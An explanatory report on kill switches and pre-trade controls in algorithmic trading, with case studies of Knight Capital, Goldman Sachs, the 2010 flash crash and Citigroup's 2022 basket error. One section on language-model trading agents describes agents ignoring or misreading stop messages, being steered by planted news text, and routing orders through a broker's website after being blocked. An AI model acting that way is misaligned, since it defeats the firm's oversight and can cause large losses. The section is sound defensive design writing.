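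Exchanges can slow a firm's return to trading. If a firm breaches its daily credit limit at NYSE and triggers an automatic block, the exchange needs the firm's consent before accepting its orders again. It also needs consent from the clearing firm, which settles the trades, if the trading firm has asked for that safeguard. At Cboe's futures exchange, a user can reset the kill switch only by contacting the exchange's trade desk. But the block also ends when the system restarts, so the firm has to make sure its algorithm is still off before the next trading segment.

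### How much to stop

Firms can justify a narrow stop on less suspicion, but a broad stop is better when nobody knows which algorithm is at fault or when several algorithms share the same bad data. Firms need both, and could stop one algorithm first, then widen the stop if the suspicious orders continue for, say, another five seconds.

Stopping trading in a single instrument is useful when the problem is with that instrument, such as a wrong price for one share. It helps little if the same algorithm is making the same mistake in 500 others. Stopping a desk halts all of its strategies, but it may also stop hedges that another desk depends on.

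How narrowly a firm can halt trading in an emergency depends on how it set up its connections. If two algorithms share one session ID at CME Group, the exchange's session-level switch will stop both. The exchange enforces blocks at its three levels independently, so a firm that has used more than one level may have to lift each block before it can resume trading.

### Who may press it

FIA says that both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate a firm's switch. For switches that exchanges provide, it wants firms to register the staff who may use them and the screen to warn users of the consequences.

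RTS 6 requires a policy on using the kill switch but does not specify how many people must approve its use. Requiring a second person's approval can prevent mistakes, but it delays the stop. If a real fault loses $4,000 a second, waiting 30 seconds for approval costs $120,000. Suppose one request in ten is a mistake that the second person would catch. If a needless stop costs $5,000, the second approval saves an average of $500 per request but costs an average of $108,000. If a needless stop shuts down a market maker at a cost of $2 million, the average saving rises to $200,000, so a second approval may be worth the delay.

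One person should be enough to authorize most stops. Even when a full shutdown would be very expensive, one person could pause the suspect algorithm immediately and then ask a colleague whether to shut down the rest. Requiring two people makes more sense for restarting, when speed matters less.

NYSE recently changed its mind about who should be able to use the kill switch. Floor brokers trade on the exchange floor on behalf of other firms. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026), the exchange decided in 2025 that floor brokers trading under a member firm's ID could no longer set risk controls or use the kill switch for those orders, because it wanted only the member firm to be in charge. Brokers and member firms both objected that floor brokers see market changes in real time and can react promptly. In February 2026 NYSE filed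 to let member firms give their floor brokers the kill switch and most of the other controls. A single owner makes responsibility clearer, but these users preferred that people close to the trading have the switch.

### A path that survives the fault

A stop button inside the trading program may freeze when the program does. FIA therefore says that a firm's switch may be separate from the trading program, and that exchanges should offer a way to view and cancel orders without the normal trading connection. But a major network failure at the firm may cut off this route too.

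At that point the only automatic protection left is cancel-on-disconnect, a service through which an exchange tries to cancel a session's resting orders when it detects that the connection has broken. The service applies to each session separately, and FIA's 2015 guide calls it best-effort, so some orders may survive. It also may not help a client that connects through a broker, because the broker's link to the exchange may still be working when the client's link to the broker fails. FIA found in 2015 that brokers typically could not pass such a disconnection on to the exchange, and its 2024 guidance repeats the point, so the client has to contact the broker.

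Cancel-on-disconnect suits a market maker, whose quotes quickly go out of date when unattended. It can hurt a firm whose resting orders are hedges, since even a brief disconnection would cancel them. FIA wants the service to be optional for this reason.

It would probably not have helped Tyler Capital, whose trading system was still connected to the exchange when the London staff could no longer monitor it. To guard against that kind of failure, a firm can set its trading system to pause if it stops receiving a regular signal from the monitoring staff.

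The routes fail in different ways, so a firm needs more than one:

| Way to stop | If the trading program freezes | If the firm's network fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button in the trading program | May freeze too | Cannot cancel resting orders | Shares the program's faults |
| Block at the firm's gateway | Still works | Cannot cancel resting orders | Does nothing about orders already sent |
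| Online tool of the exchange or broker | Still works | Needs a separate connection | Covers only that exchange or broker |
| Cancel-on-disconnect | Works only if the connection also breaks | Tries to cancel resting orders | Removes useful orders too |
| Telephone call | Still works | Needs a separate phone line | Slow |

### The firm's switch, the broker's and the exchange's

The firm's own switch can be the most precise because the firm knows which algorithm sent each order and which orders are hedges. It can also act on every exchange at once, but it is the most likely to fail along with the firm's other systems.

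A broker's switch still works when the client's systems are down or the client is slow to act. Under RTS 6, a broker that gives clients direct access to a venue must identify each client's trading desks and traders by a unique code, which should allow the broker to stop one trader without stopping the whole client. In practice, the broker's tools may be less precise. According to Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)*, a trading firm can cancel individual orders on the futures exchange, but a clearing firm can cancel or block only by firm ID. A clearing firm may also not know that an order it cancels was hedging a position held elsewhere.

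The exchange has the most reliable record of which orders are live, and it can reject an order that has already left the firm. But it can act only in its own market. A firm that trades on five exchanges needs a program that sends all five stop commands together and shows which exchanges have confirmed. Under NYSE's rule, the exchange's controls supplement a member's own and do not replace them.

The firm's kill switch should normally act first, with the broker's and the exchange's as backups. One of the backups should act first if the firm suspects a fault in its own gateway or if many orders are in flight.

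### Systems run by a supplier

Many firms trade with algorithms that another company built or operates. Under RTS 6, the firm remains fully responsible for them. ESMA expects the outsourcing contract to let the firm monitor, suspend or terminate the trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or intervention.

In practice, the most important word in this expectation is "intervention". The firm needs to control a point that every order must pass through. It could route the supplier's orders through its own gateway or, if the supplier connects directly to the exchange under the firm's membership, hold the administrator rights to the exchange's kill switch for that session. A contract that obliges the supplier to stop on request does not meet the expectation, because the firm still depends on somebody at the supplier answering the phone.

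The firm also needs to receive drop copies directly, or it will depend on the supplier to find out what it owns after the stop. The supplier should not be able to lift the block. A supplier may reasonably worry that the firm will interrupt a strategy it does not understand and leave a hedge half finished. The two can agree on a procedure for this in advance, but the firm should have the final say because it bears the loss.

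### Trading agents built on language models

In a language-model trading agent, the model decides what to do and carries it out by calling other software, for example to read prices or place orders. A firm should not rely on sending the agent a message to stop trading as its kill switch.

A message telling the model to stop is only one more input, and the model may respond differently to the same input each time. It may misread the instruction or give more weight to other text, including text that an attacker has planted in a news story. It may also take several seconds to finish its current step before it processes the message. If losses run at $4,000 a second, an eight-second delay costs $32,000.

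Trading may continue even if the agent obeys a stop command. Suppose the agent has passed the fund's order for 200,000 shares to an ordinary execution algorithm. The agent could truthfully report that it had stopped while the algorithm kept sending child orders.

The kill switch should revoke the agent's permission to enter orders at a gateway that the agent cannot change. The agent should never hold the exchange password. It sends requests to the gateway, which checks that the agent still has permission and then sends the order over the firm's own connection. When somebody presses the switch, the gateway refuses all further requests from the agent and from any other program acting on its behalf. The firm's stop program cancels the resting orders and stops the execution algorithms that the agent started.

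Revoking an agent's permission to trade must block every route to the market. An agent that can also control a web browser might place the same order through a broker's website. The firm can tell the agent about the stop afterwards, which may keep it from mistaking rejected orders for a technical error and resubmitting them in another form. But the stop must work even if the agent ignores the message.

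The trading rules already require some controls on people that don't depend on their cooperation. RTS 6, for example, requires a firm to block a trader's orders automatically when it becomes aware that the trader lacks permission to trade an instrument. FIA says its 2024 practices apply to artificial intelligence as well as older technology.

Financial regulators' guidance on AI agents has concentrated on approval and oversight. For example, the Financial Stability Board proposed in 2026 that humans approve high-risk actions. ESMA's briefing discusses generative AI mainly as a source of trading signals, but its expectation about suppliers is probably more useful for designing a kill switch, because many firms will run their agents on a model hosted by another company. A firm may be unable to switch off that model, but it can reject the agent's orders.

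## How interventions have enlarged losses

A kill switch does not limit losses while staff are trying other fixes instead of using it. At Knight Capital in 2012, engineers tried to repair an order router while it was still trading, and the repair spread the fault. At Goldman Sachs a year later, an employee repeatedly lifted an automatic block that was working correctly. On 6 May 2010, many firms protected themselves by pausing trading or leaving the market, which removed buyers as prices fell.

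### Knight Capital: a repair that spread the fault

The fullest account of the Knight incident is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders and sent them to trading venues. SMARS still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a function that counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that function to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if an order activated Power Peg,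 it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server kept Power Peg and would still activate it when an order carried the flag. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

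Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails began at about 8:01, which left almost an hour and a half to find the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers processed the retail orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were full but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million, compared with an early figure of $440 million.

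In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### What Knight's staff could see

Senior staff at Knight noticed a problem at the open, when PMON, the firm's main risk monitoring tool, showed a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. This account temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order.

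PMON had several weaknesses:

- It tracked positions only after trades had happened and had no link to order entry, so it could not stop an order.
- It produced no automated alerts about the firm's exposure. Somebody had to be watching.
- It did not display limits. The person watching had to remember that the account's limit was $2 million.
- Its figures ran late when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate on the morning when staff most needed them.

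The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

Knight accumulated $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, counting purchases and short sales together, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a program that automatically enforced the $2 million limit would have stopped trading within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but it had not linked the 33 Account to any such control.

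Such a limit has to add purchases and short sales together. Subtracting one from the other leaves only $350 million, about 5% of the total. A limit based on this net figure would have triggered much later, and a screen showing only the net figure would have made the problem look far smaller than it was.

### Diagnose first or disconnect first

Since staff saw the positions at the open, they probably spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which worked on the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Further parent orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

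Removing recently installed code is a common response to a new fault, and it would have worked if the new code had caused the fault. Here the new code was the only thing preventing the fault on seven of the eight servers. Comparing the servers' output before the removal might have shown this, because only one was malfunctioning.

Testing a theory on a live system can increase expected losses even when the theory is probably right. Suppose Knight's orders were spread evenly across the servers, and staff were 80% sure that the new code was causing the losses. Removing it had an 80% chance of ending the losses and a 20% chance of making them eight times as fast, so the expected rate of loss was 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 times the original rate. Under these assumptions, staff would have needed to be more than 87.5% sure for the repair to be better than doing nothing. If they had disconnected the router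 first, a wrong guess would have wasted only time.

Staff did not know the odds or how expensive a wrong guess could be. The SEC does not estimate how much the repair added to the loss, and the amount may be well below what an eightfold increase would suggest. But changing a live system can expose parts that still work to the fault, which is a reason to disconnect the system before trying a repair.

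Knight also had a reason to keep SMARS connected. The system accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it at the open would have stranded customers' orders. Suppose this would have cost Knight $20 million in lost business and compensation. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second, so another ten minutes of diagnosis would have cost about $102 million. Under the earlier stopping rule, disconnecting was worthwhile if the probability of a fault exceeded 20 / (20 + 102), or about 16%. As billions of dollars of unexplained positions built up, the probability must soon have been far higher.

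This calculation relies on hindsight. Staff did not have a reliable running total of the loss, and part of the $460 million probably came from getting rid of the positions afterwards. But even if disconnecting had cost $100 million, the threshold would have been only about 50%.

### What a written procedure would have changed

Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents. The SEC concluded that it needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a faulty system. Such a procedure could have been short:

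- If positions build up that nobody can match to an order, and nobody can explain them within two minutes, disconnect the router.
- Any senior person in technology, trading or risk may do this alone.
- Nobody changes the code on a router that is connected to the market.
- Diagnosis continues offline, using the router's records.

If Knight had disconnected after five minutes and its losses had grown at a steady rate, it would have lost about $51 million. The rule against live changes would also have kept the fault on one server. But a procedure depends on the information available to staff, and staff using PMON could easily have missed a breached limit because the screen did not show the limit.

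A written procedure for installing code might have prevented the incident. The SEC says that a second person checking the installation could have found the server that was missed, and that monitoring the 97 e-mails could have prevented the losses. A program that compared orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could also easily have detected the mismatch.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes. It responded by restricting that system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for fixing only that problem instead of looking at its controls more broadly. An incident procedure can have the same weakness if it covers how to recognise the last fault but not when staff should disconnect a system they don't understand.

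### Goldman Sachs: a working block switched off

At Goldman Sachs, an automatic control stopped faulty orders, but an employee let them through. Goldman's matching engine compared the firm's own indications of interest in trading options with customers' orders. These indications were supposed to stay inside the engine until they matched a customer's order. According to SEC (2015), a configuration error on 20 August 2013 turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour.

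Goldman's price checks should have caught many of these orders, but they were much looser before the market opened than during regular trading. The next safeguard was a set of blocks that stopped outgoing options orders when the message rate exceeded a limit. Goldman called these circuit breakers, a term that more often refers to market-wide trading halts.

Financial Advisor's *Wall Street's Big Banks Waging All-Out Technological Arms Race* reports that the blocks had cut the connection to the exchanges by 8:44 a.m. At 9:01, an employee noticed the block and lifted it. Orders surged out again, and within minutes the volume triggered another block, then several more. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the SEC's order, staff repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterward.

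The employee worked in Mission Control, a unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. He believed he had authority to lift the blocks, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) adds that the options traders had not authorised him to lift the blocks, and that Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without telling Mission Control. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the blocks and that the responsible staff did not fully understand it.

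Unlike Knight's staff, he had time to investigate. The erroneous orders did not trade until regular trading began at 9:30, almost half an hour after he first lifted a block. Keeping the block might have delayed legitimate orders for the open, but he could have used the time to ask the options traders what the orders were.

A message-rate block cannot distinguish a fault from a busy morning, so it was not absurd to think that the first one was a false alarm. But each further block should have made him more suspicious. Suppose that one block in 20 is caused by a real fault, that a fault always triggers another block after somebody lifts the first, and that a busy period does so 20% of the time. The probability of a real fault then rises like this:

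| Blocks in a row | Probability of a real fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 87% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a fault is more likely than a busy period to trigger another block. Someone who treats each block as a separate nuisance ignores the best available evidence of a fault, which is that the blocks keep recurring.

Staff may also have had a better reason for lifting some of the blocks. Before the open, Goldman had stopped creating the orders and begun cancelling those it had already sent. If the blocks also held back cancellations, staff would have had to lift them to get the cancellations out. It is unclear from the SEC's published summary whether this happened, but the possibility is another argument for FIA's advice that message limits should never reject a cancellation.

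Goldman did not cancel all of the orders in time. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the open. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but it lost about $38 million because the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. No firm should count on such relief when deciding whether to lift a block.

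Goldman paid $7 million without admitting or denying the findings. *Bridging the Week* (National Law Review, 2015) doubts that the case was as clear as the SEC made it look. It suggests Goldman could have argued that its policies were reasonable but imperfect, and that a few employees had failed to follow them. That may be a fair defence, since the rule requires only reasonably designed controls. But the design still looks weak, because one person could lift the same block repeatedly while everyone else assumed he was allowed to.

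### When many firms stop at once

The main problem on 6 May 2010 was that too many firms stopped buying at about the same time. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator.

At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a large investor started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few new investors were buying.

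FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* shows how far investors' selling exceeded their buying. By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors reducing their exposure had sold a net total of about 80,000, while those increasing it had bought only about 50,000. In four and a half minutes, the futures fell 5% and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell 6%. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

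In the stock market, many trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and people at the firms then had to decide whether to resume. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that traders worried about bad data, their own losses and their risk limits. Traders also worried that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades and leave them with unhedged positions. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about and that their strategies could not handle. Some firms offered worse prices or traded smaller amounts, and others withdrew completely.

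Internalisers, which normally fill customers' orders from their own holdings, stayed in the market but also made matters worse. That afternoon they sent most of these orders to the public markets instead, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This protected the internalisers from buying falling shares but sent more sell orders to exchanges that had lost many of their buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less.

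An invented example shows how reasonable pauses can combine to do this. Ten firms each stand ready to buy $10 million of shares for every 1% the price falls, so together they can absorb $100 million for each 1%. If an investor sells $250 million and nobody pauses, the price falls by 2.5%. Now suppose three firms pause after a fall of 2%, another three after 2.5% and the last four after 2.8%:

| Fall in price | Firms still buying | Amount they absorb | Left to sell |
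|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% to 2% | 10 | $200 million | $50 million |
| 2% to 2.5% | 7 | $35 million | $15 million |
| 2.5% to 2.8% | 4 | $12 million | $3 million |
| Beyond 2.8% | 0 | Nothing | $3 million |

The last $3 million found no buyers. Using different thresholds did not help the firms, because each firm that left made the price fall faster towards the next threshold. The firms turned a 2.5% fall into a collapse by each limiting its own loss.

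### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's Stop Logic automatically triggered the halt that preceded the recovery in Chicago. Stop Logic interrupts trading when stop-loss orders threaten to set off a cascade. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause came exactly at the day's low, and the SEC and CFTC (2010) date the start of the rebound to it.

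One recovery is weak evidence that the pause caused it, because a halt that triggers only after an extreme fall will often come close to the bottom. But there is some reason to think the pause helped. The large seller's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, after the recovery had begun, so the end of its selling did not cause the recovery. The pause also gave buyers a moment to place orders without trading against a falling price.

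The pause covered the futures market but not the closely linked stock market. Some shares kept collapsing after futures had begun to recover, because sell orders were still reaching exchanges with few buyers. US regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

When a firm pauses its own trading, it typically removes its bids while everyone else can still sell. The futures halt stopped selling too, while new bids could build up. A market can therefore benefit from a short trading halt but suffer if many firms leave at once.

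### Whether halts pull prices towards them

Market-wide halts may also cause the selling they are meant to stop. Suppose an exchange closes for the day if its index falls by 7%, and the index is already down 6.5%. An investor who needs cash that afternoon has a reason to sell immediately. If many investors do so, their selling pushes the index down to the 7% limit and triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

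Subrahmanyam argued in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders bring their trades forward because they fear a halt will lock them in. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as the market nears the threshold, because they do not want to be stuck with them during a halt. Their selling lowers prices and makes the halt more likely.

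On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day if the move reached 7%. The index hit both thresholds that day. It hit both again on 7 January, reaching 7% about a minute after trading resumed from the pause. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

The speed of the second fall fits the magnet effect well, but investors had other reasons to sell. The economy looked weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also fell by about 5% on 11 January, when the rule was no longer in force. The halts probably made the two falls faster, but it is hard to say how much of either fall they caused.

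In the United States, by contrast, the S&P 500 fell by the 7% needed to trigger a 15-minute halt on four days in March 2020, but did not reach the next threshold of 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. These cases show that a halt need not lead straight to the next one, though they do not rule out that prices are pulled towards the first threshold.

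The distance between the thresholds may explain part of the difference. China set the threshold for closing the market for the day only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a pause, so investors returning from the pause had good reason to sell quickly. The American gap is six points, and for most of the day the second threshold triggers only another 15-minute halt. On this evidence, a short halt is less likely to prompt selling if investors expect to be able to trade again soon.

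### AI-driven firms stopping together

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could amplify a shock if firms relying on similar models or data took increasingly similar positions and responded to stress in the same way. In 2026, Breeden raised a related concern that AI agents could trigger market meltdowns.

This concern is mostly about firms selling together, but they could do similar damage by withdrawing together. If ten market makers used the same model to detect abnormal trading, they might all pause at 2% in the example above. The remaining $50 million would have no buyers, compared with $3 million when the thresholds differed. A supplier could cause the same effect by switching off a widely used model, even if every trading firm using it had a well-designed kill switch.

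So far, this argument is mainly theoretical, supported by what conventional programs did in 2010. Similar models may also react differently if the firms using them have different positions, clients and limits. A supervisor could get some evidence by asking firms which suppliers they share and at what point each would stop trading.

The 2010 flash crash is also relevant to the market-wide kill switches that the Bank of England is studying. A switch that cancelled only AI-driven firms' orders could remove bids while other investors kept selling. A short trading halt for everyone would avoid this, as long as it also covered closely linked markets.

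### Four ways an intervention fails

Each type of failure needs a different safeguard. A partial stop can leave erroneous orders at an exchange, as happened at Goldman, or leave a linked market trading, as happened in 2010. It can also leave the firm with an unhedged position.

| Failure | How it enlarges the loss | Example | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Staff change the wrong part of a system that is still trading | Knight removed working code from seven servers | Disconnect before attempting a repair |
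| Control removed | Somebody lifts a block without finding out why it triggered | A Goldman employee repeatedly restored the flow of orders | Treat repeated blocks as evidence of a fault |
| Partial stop | Some orders, connections or linked markets stay live | Goldman stopped creating orders, but many of those already sent still traded | Check that every erroneous order is dead and every related market is covered |
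| Common withdrawal | Many firms remove their orders while others keep selling | Buyers left the US share market in May 2010 | Use narrow pauses in firms and short halts across linked markets |

Safeguards against wrong diagnosis can conflict with safeguards against many firms withdrawing at once. Knight should have disconnected quickly, but if every market maker disconnects whenever prices look strange, the market loses its buyers. A firm can reduce the conflict by responding differently to different signals. Positions that match no order point to a fault inside the firm and justify disconnecting immediately. A sharp fall in prices that other firms also see may be real, and a market maker can often respond by quoting smaller amounts at more cautious prices before it leaves the market altogether.

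## Designing limits and warnings that traders can override

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader could have cancelled it at either of two pop-up boxes but clicked past both. The main accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total after it agreed to settle.

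### A basket 7,600 times too large

The trader's desk sold clients derivatives that track share indices, and hedged itself by trading the shares. That morning, on a UK public holiday, the trader needed a basket of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. Traders could use a spreadsheet tool to work out a basket's contents, but it was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

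PTE let traders enter the size of a basket either in dollars or in index units, in separate fields. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the dollar field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the mistake multiplied the order by more than 7,600. PTE created 349 orders in 13 countries.

The trader then checked one field, "Value at Benchmark", which normally multiplies the number of units by their price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price, a value programmers often use to mark missing data, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and carried on, perhaps because a minus sign looks natural on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. A blank field would probably have made the trader look elsewhere.

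At 08:56 PTE opened a pop-up headed "Trade Limit Warning" with 711 messages, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the messages concerned hard blocks and the rest concerned soft blocks, which the trader could override. The warning about the basket's total value, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without scrolling down.

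PTE cancelled only the orders that had hit a hard block. It then opened another box, "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trader enters the basket in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard blocks cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| PTE sends the rest to CitiSmart, the firm's electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
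| CitiSmart rejects some on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart accepts the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart later suspends some | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders that CitiSmart never suspends | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancels | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |
| Citigroup's loss | | $48 million |

The automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. But the basket was so large that the 42 orders they never suspended were still worth more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup was lucky in its choice of algorithm, which spread the selling over the whole day, so in almost 14 minutes the algorithm sold less than 1% of what it had accepted.

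### From 08:56 to 09:10:30

The trader was the first person at Citigroup to recognise the error, although two other teams were supposed to be watching.

- **08:48:** The team that monitors the firm's own algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave.
- **08:54:** The trader enters the basket in PTE.
- **08:56:** The trader clicks through both pop-ups.
- **08:56:40:** The algorithm starts work. Within six seconds, CitiSmart produces 284 alerts, one for each accepted order, because each is worth more than $25 million.
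- **About 09:01:** An index of European shares outside the UK is just over 4% below its previous close.
- **09:07:** The trader opens a risk screen to check that a junior colleague has booked the client's trade. It should show a long position of $1.075 billion, but shows a short position of $800 million that is growing quickly.
- **09:10:30:** After several attempts, the trader cancels the basket.
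- **09:31:** A second monitoring team reports the problem by e-mail.

Cancelling the orders took up to three and a half minutes from when the trader opened the risk screen, about a quarter of the time they were live.

The desk covering for the absent team usually monitored clients' orders. It did not escalate the 284 alerts, even though the monitoring screen linked them all to one desk and one trader. While the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the fall, telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. They learned from a senior manager that the cause was their own firm's trade, after the trader had cancelled it. One position on the absent team had also been vacant for a year.

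The second team had the opposite problem, because its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts that CitiSmart generated when it suspended orders for exceeding message limits. The team could therefore see only a small part of the basket. The team e-mailed the covering desk, received no answer and followed up four hours later.

RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to produce alerts within five seconds of an event. CitiSmart's alerts about large orders appeared almost immediately but had no effect, like Knight's unread e-mails in 2012. A better design would have combined the alerts into one message, such as "One trader has sent $189 billion of sell orders in six seconds".

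The PRA describes an earlier incident in which the monitoring screen also failed to show that two orders were related. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring desk noticed the rejected purchase, split it and resubmitted 2 million shares, but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. The system also did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence.

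Banks other than Citigroup seem to have such problems too. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures that led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended positions.

### Which change would have stopped it

The simplest fix was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The firm had never installed one in London, where the only limit on a basket's total was a soft block at $100 million. The FCA found that such a hard block would have cancelled every order.

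A hard block based on trading volume would also have stopped the basket. PTE already rejected orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms if they exceeded 95% of a share's average daily volume. Every order in the basket was over that limit, but PTE had only a soft block, at 30%, for orders going to the algorithms.

| Change | Effect on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|
| Hard block on baskets above $4 billion | Stops every order |
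| Hard block on orders above 95% of average daily volume | Stops every order |
| Hard block on single orders at $250 million instead of $2 billion | Stops more orders, but up to $73 billion could still pass |
| Missing price shown as missing | Probably makes the trader check the size again |
| Pop-up that the trader must scroll through | May help, though the trader could scroll without reading |
| Suspension after a 5% price move instead of 15% | Reduces the amount sold, but only after prices have moved |
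| Prompt escalation of the 284 alerts | Leads to an earlier cancellation |

The $73 billion is an upper bound because it assumes that each of the 291 remaining orders was just under $250 million. Within two weeks, Citigroup cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and introduced both of the blocks that would have stopped every order.

A basket-level hard block needs reliable data too. PTE's soft block could not display the basket's value because a price was missing, but the confirmation box a moment later added up the individual orders. A hard block should use that sum and reject the basket if it cannot calculate a value.

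Even a working $4 billion limit would not block the same mistake on a smaller trade. If the trader had wanted to sell $500,000 of shares and typed 500,000 into the units field, the basket would have been worth $3.84 billion. Only a warning could have stopped that order, so the firm needs soft blocks that people read.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA's 2026 briefing came out of a review that began after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Under the briefing's definition, a block is hard only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it. Traders should also be unable to get around it by changing the limit or splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write hard limits into the algorithm's code.

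ESMA recommends requiring traders to do something active to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Real-time monitoring staff should be able to see soft blocks, and several in quick succession should prompt them to check for unusual trading. By these standards, PTE's soft blocks were very weak, since one click dismissed hundreds of them.

ESMA's advice to limit both parent and child orders would not have fully covered this case. Each of the 349 orders was a parent order for one company's shares, which CitiSmart then sliced into child orders. A firm could set a sensible limit for every parent order and still send far too many of them at once. It therefore also needs a limit on the whole basket, and a running total for each trader in case someone sends several baskets in a row.

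In *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, the law firm Linklaters interprets the two Citi notices to mean that British regulators now expect hard blocks on the value of a basket, the value of an order in a single share, an order's size relative to average daily volume, and an order's price.

### Sending an order past a hard block

A firm sometimes has good reason to send an order that a hard block has stopped. Article 15(6) of the European Commission's RTS 6 allows this temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if the risk function verifies the order and a designated individual authorises it.

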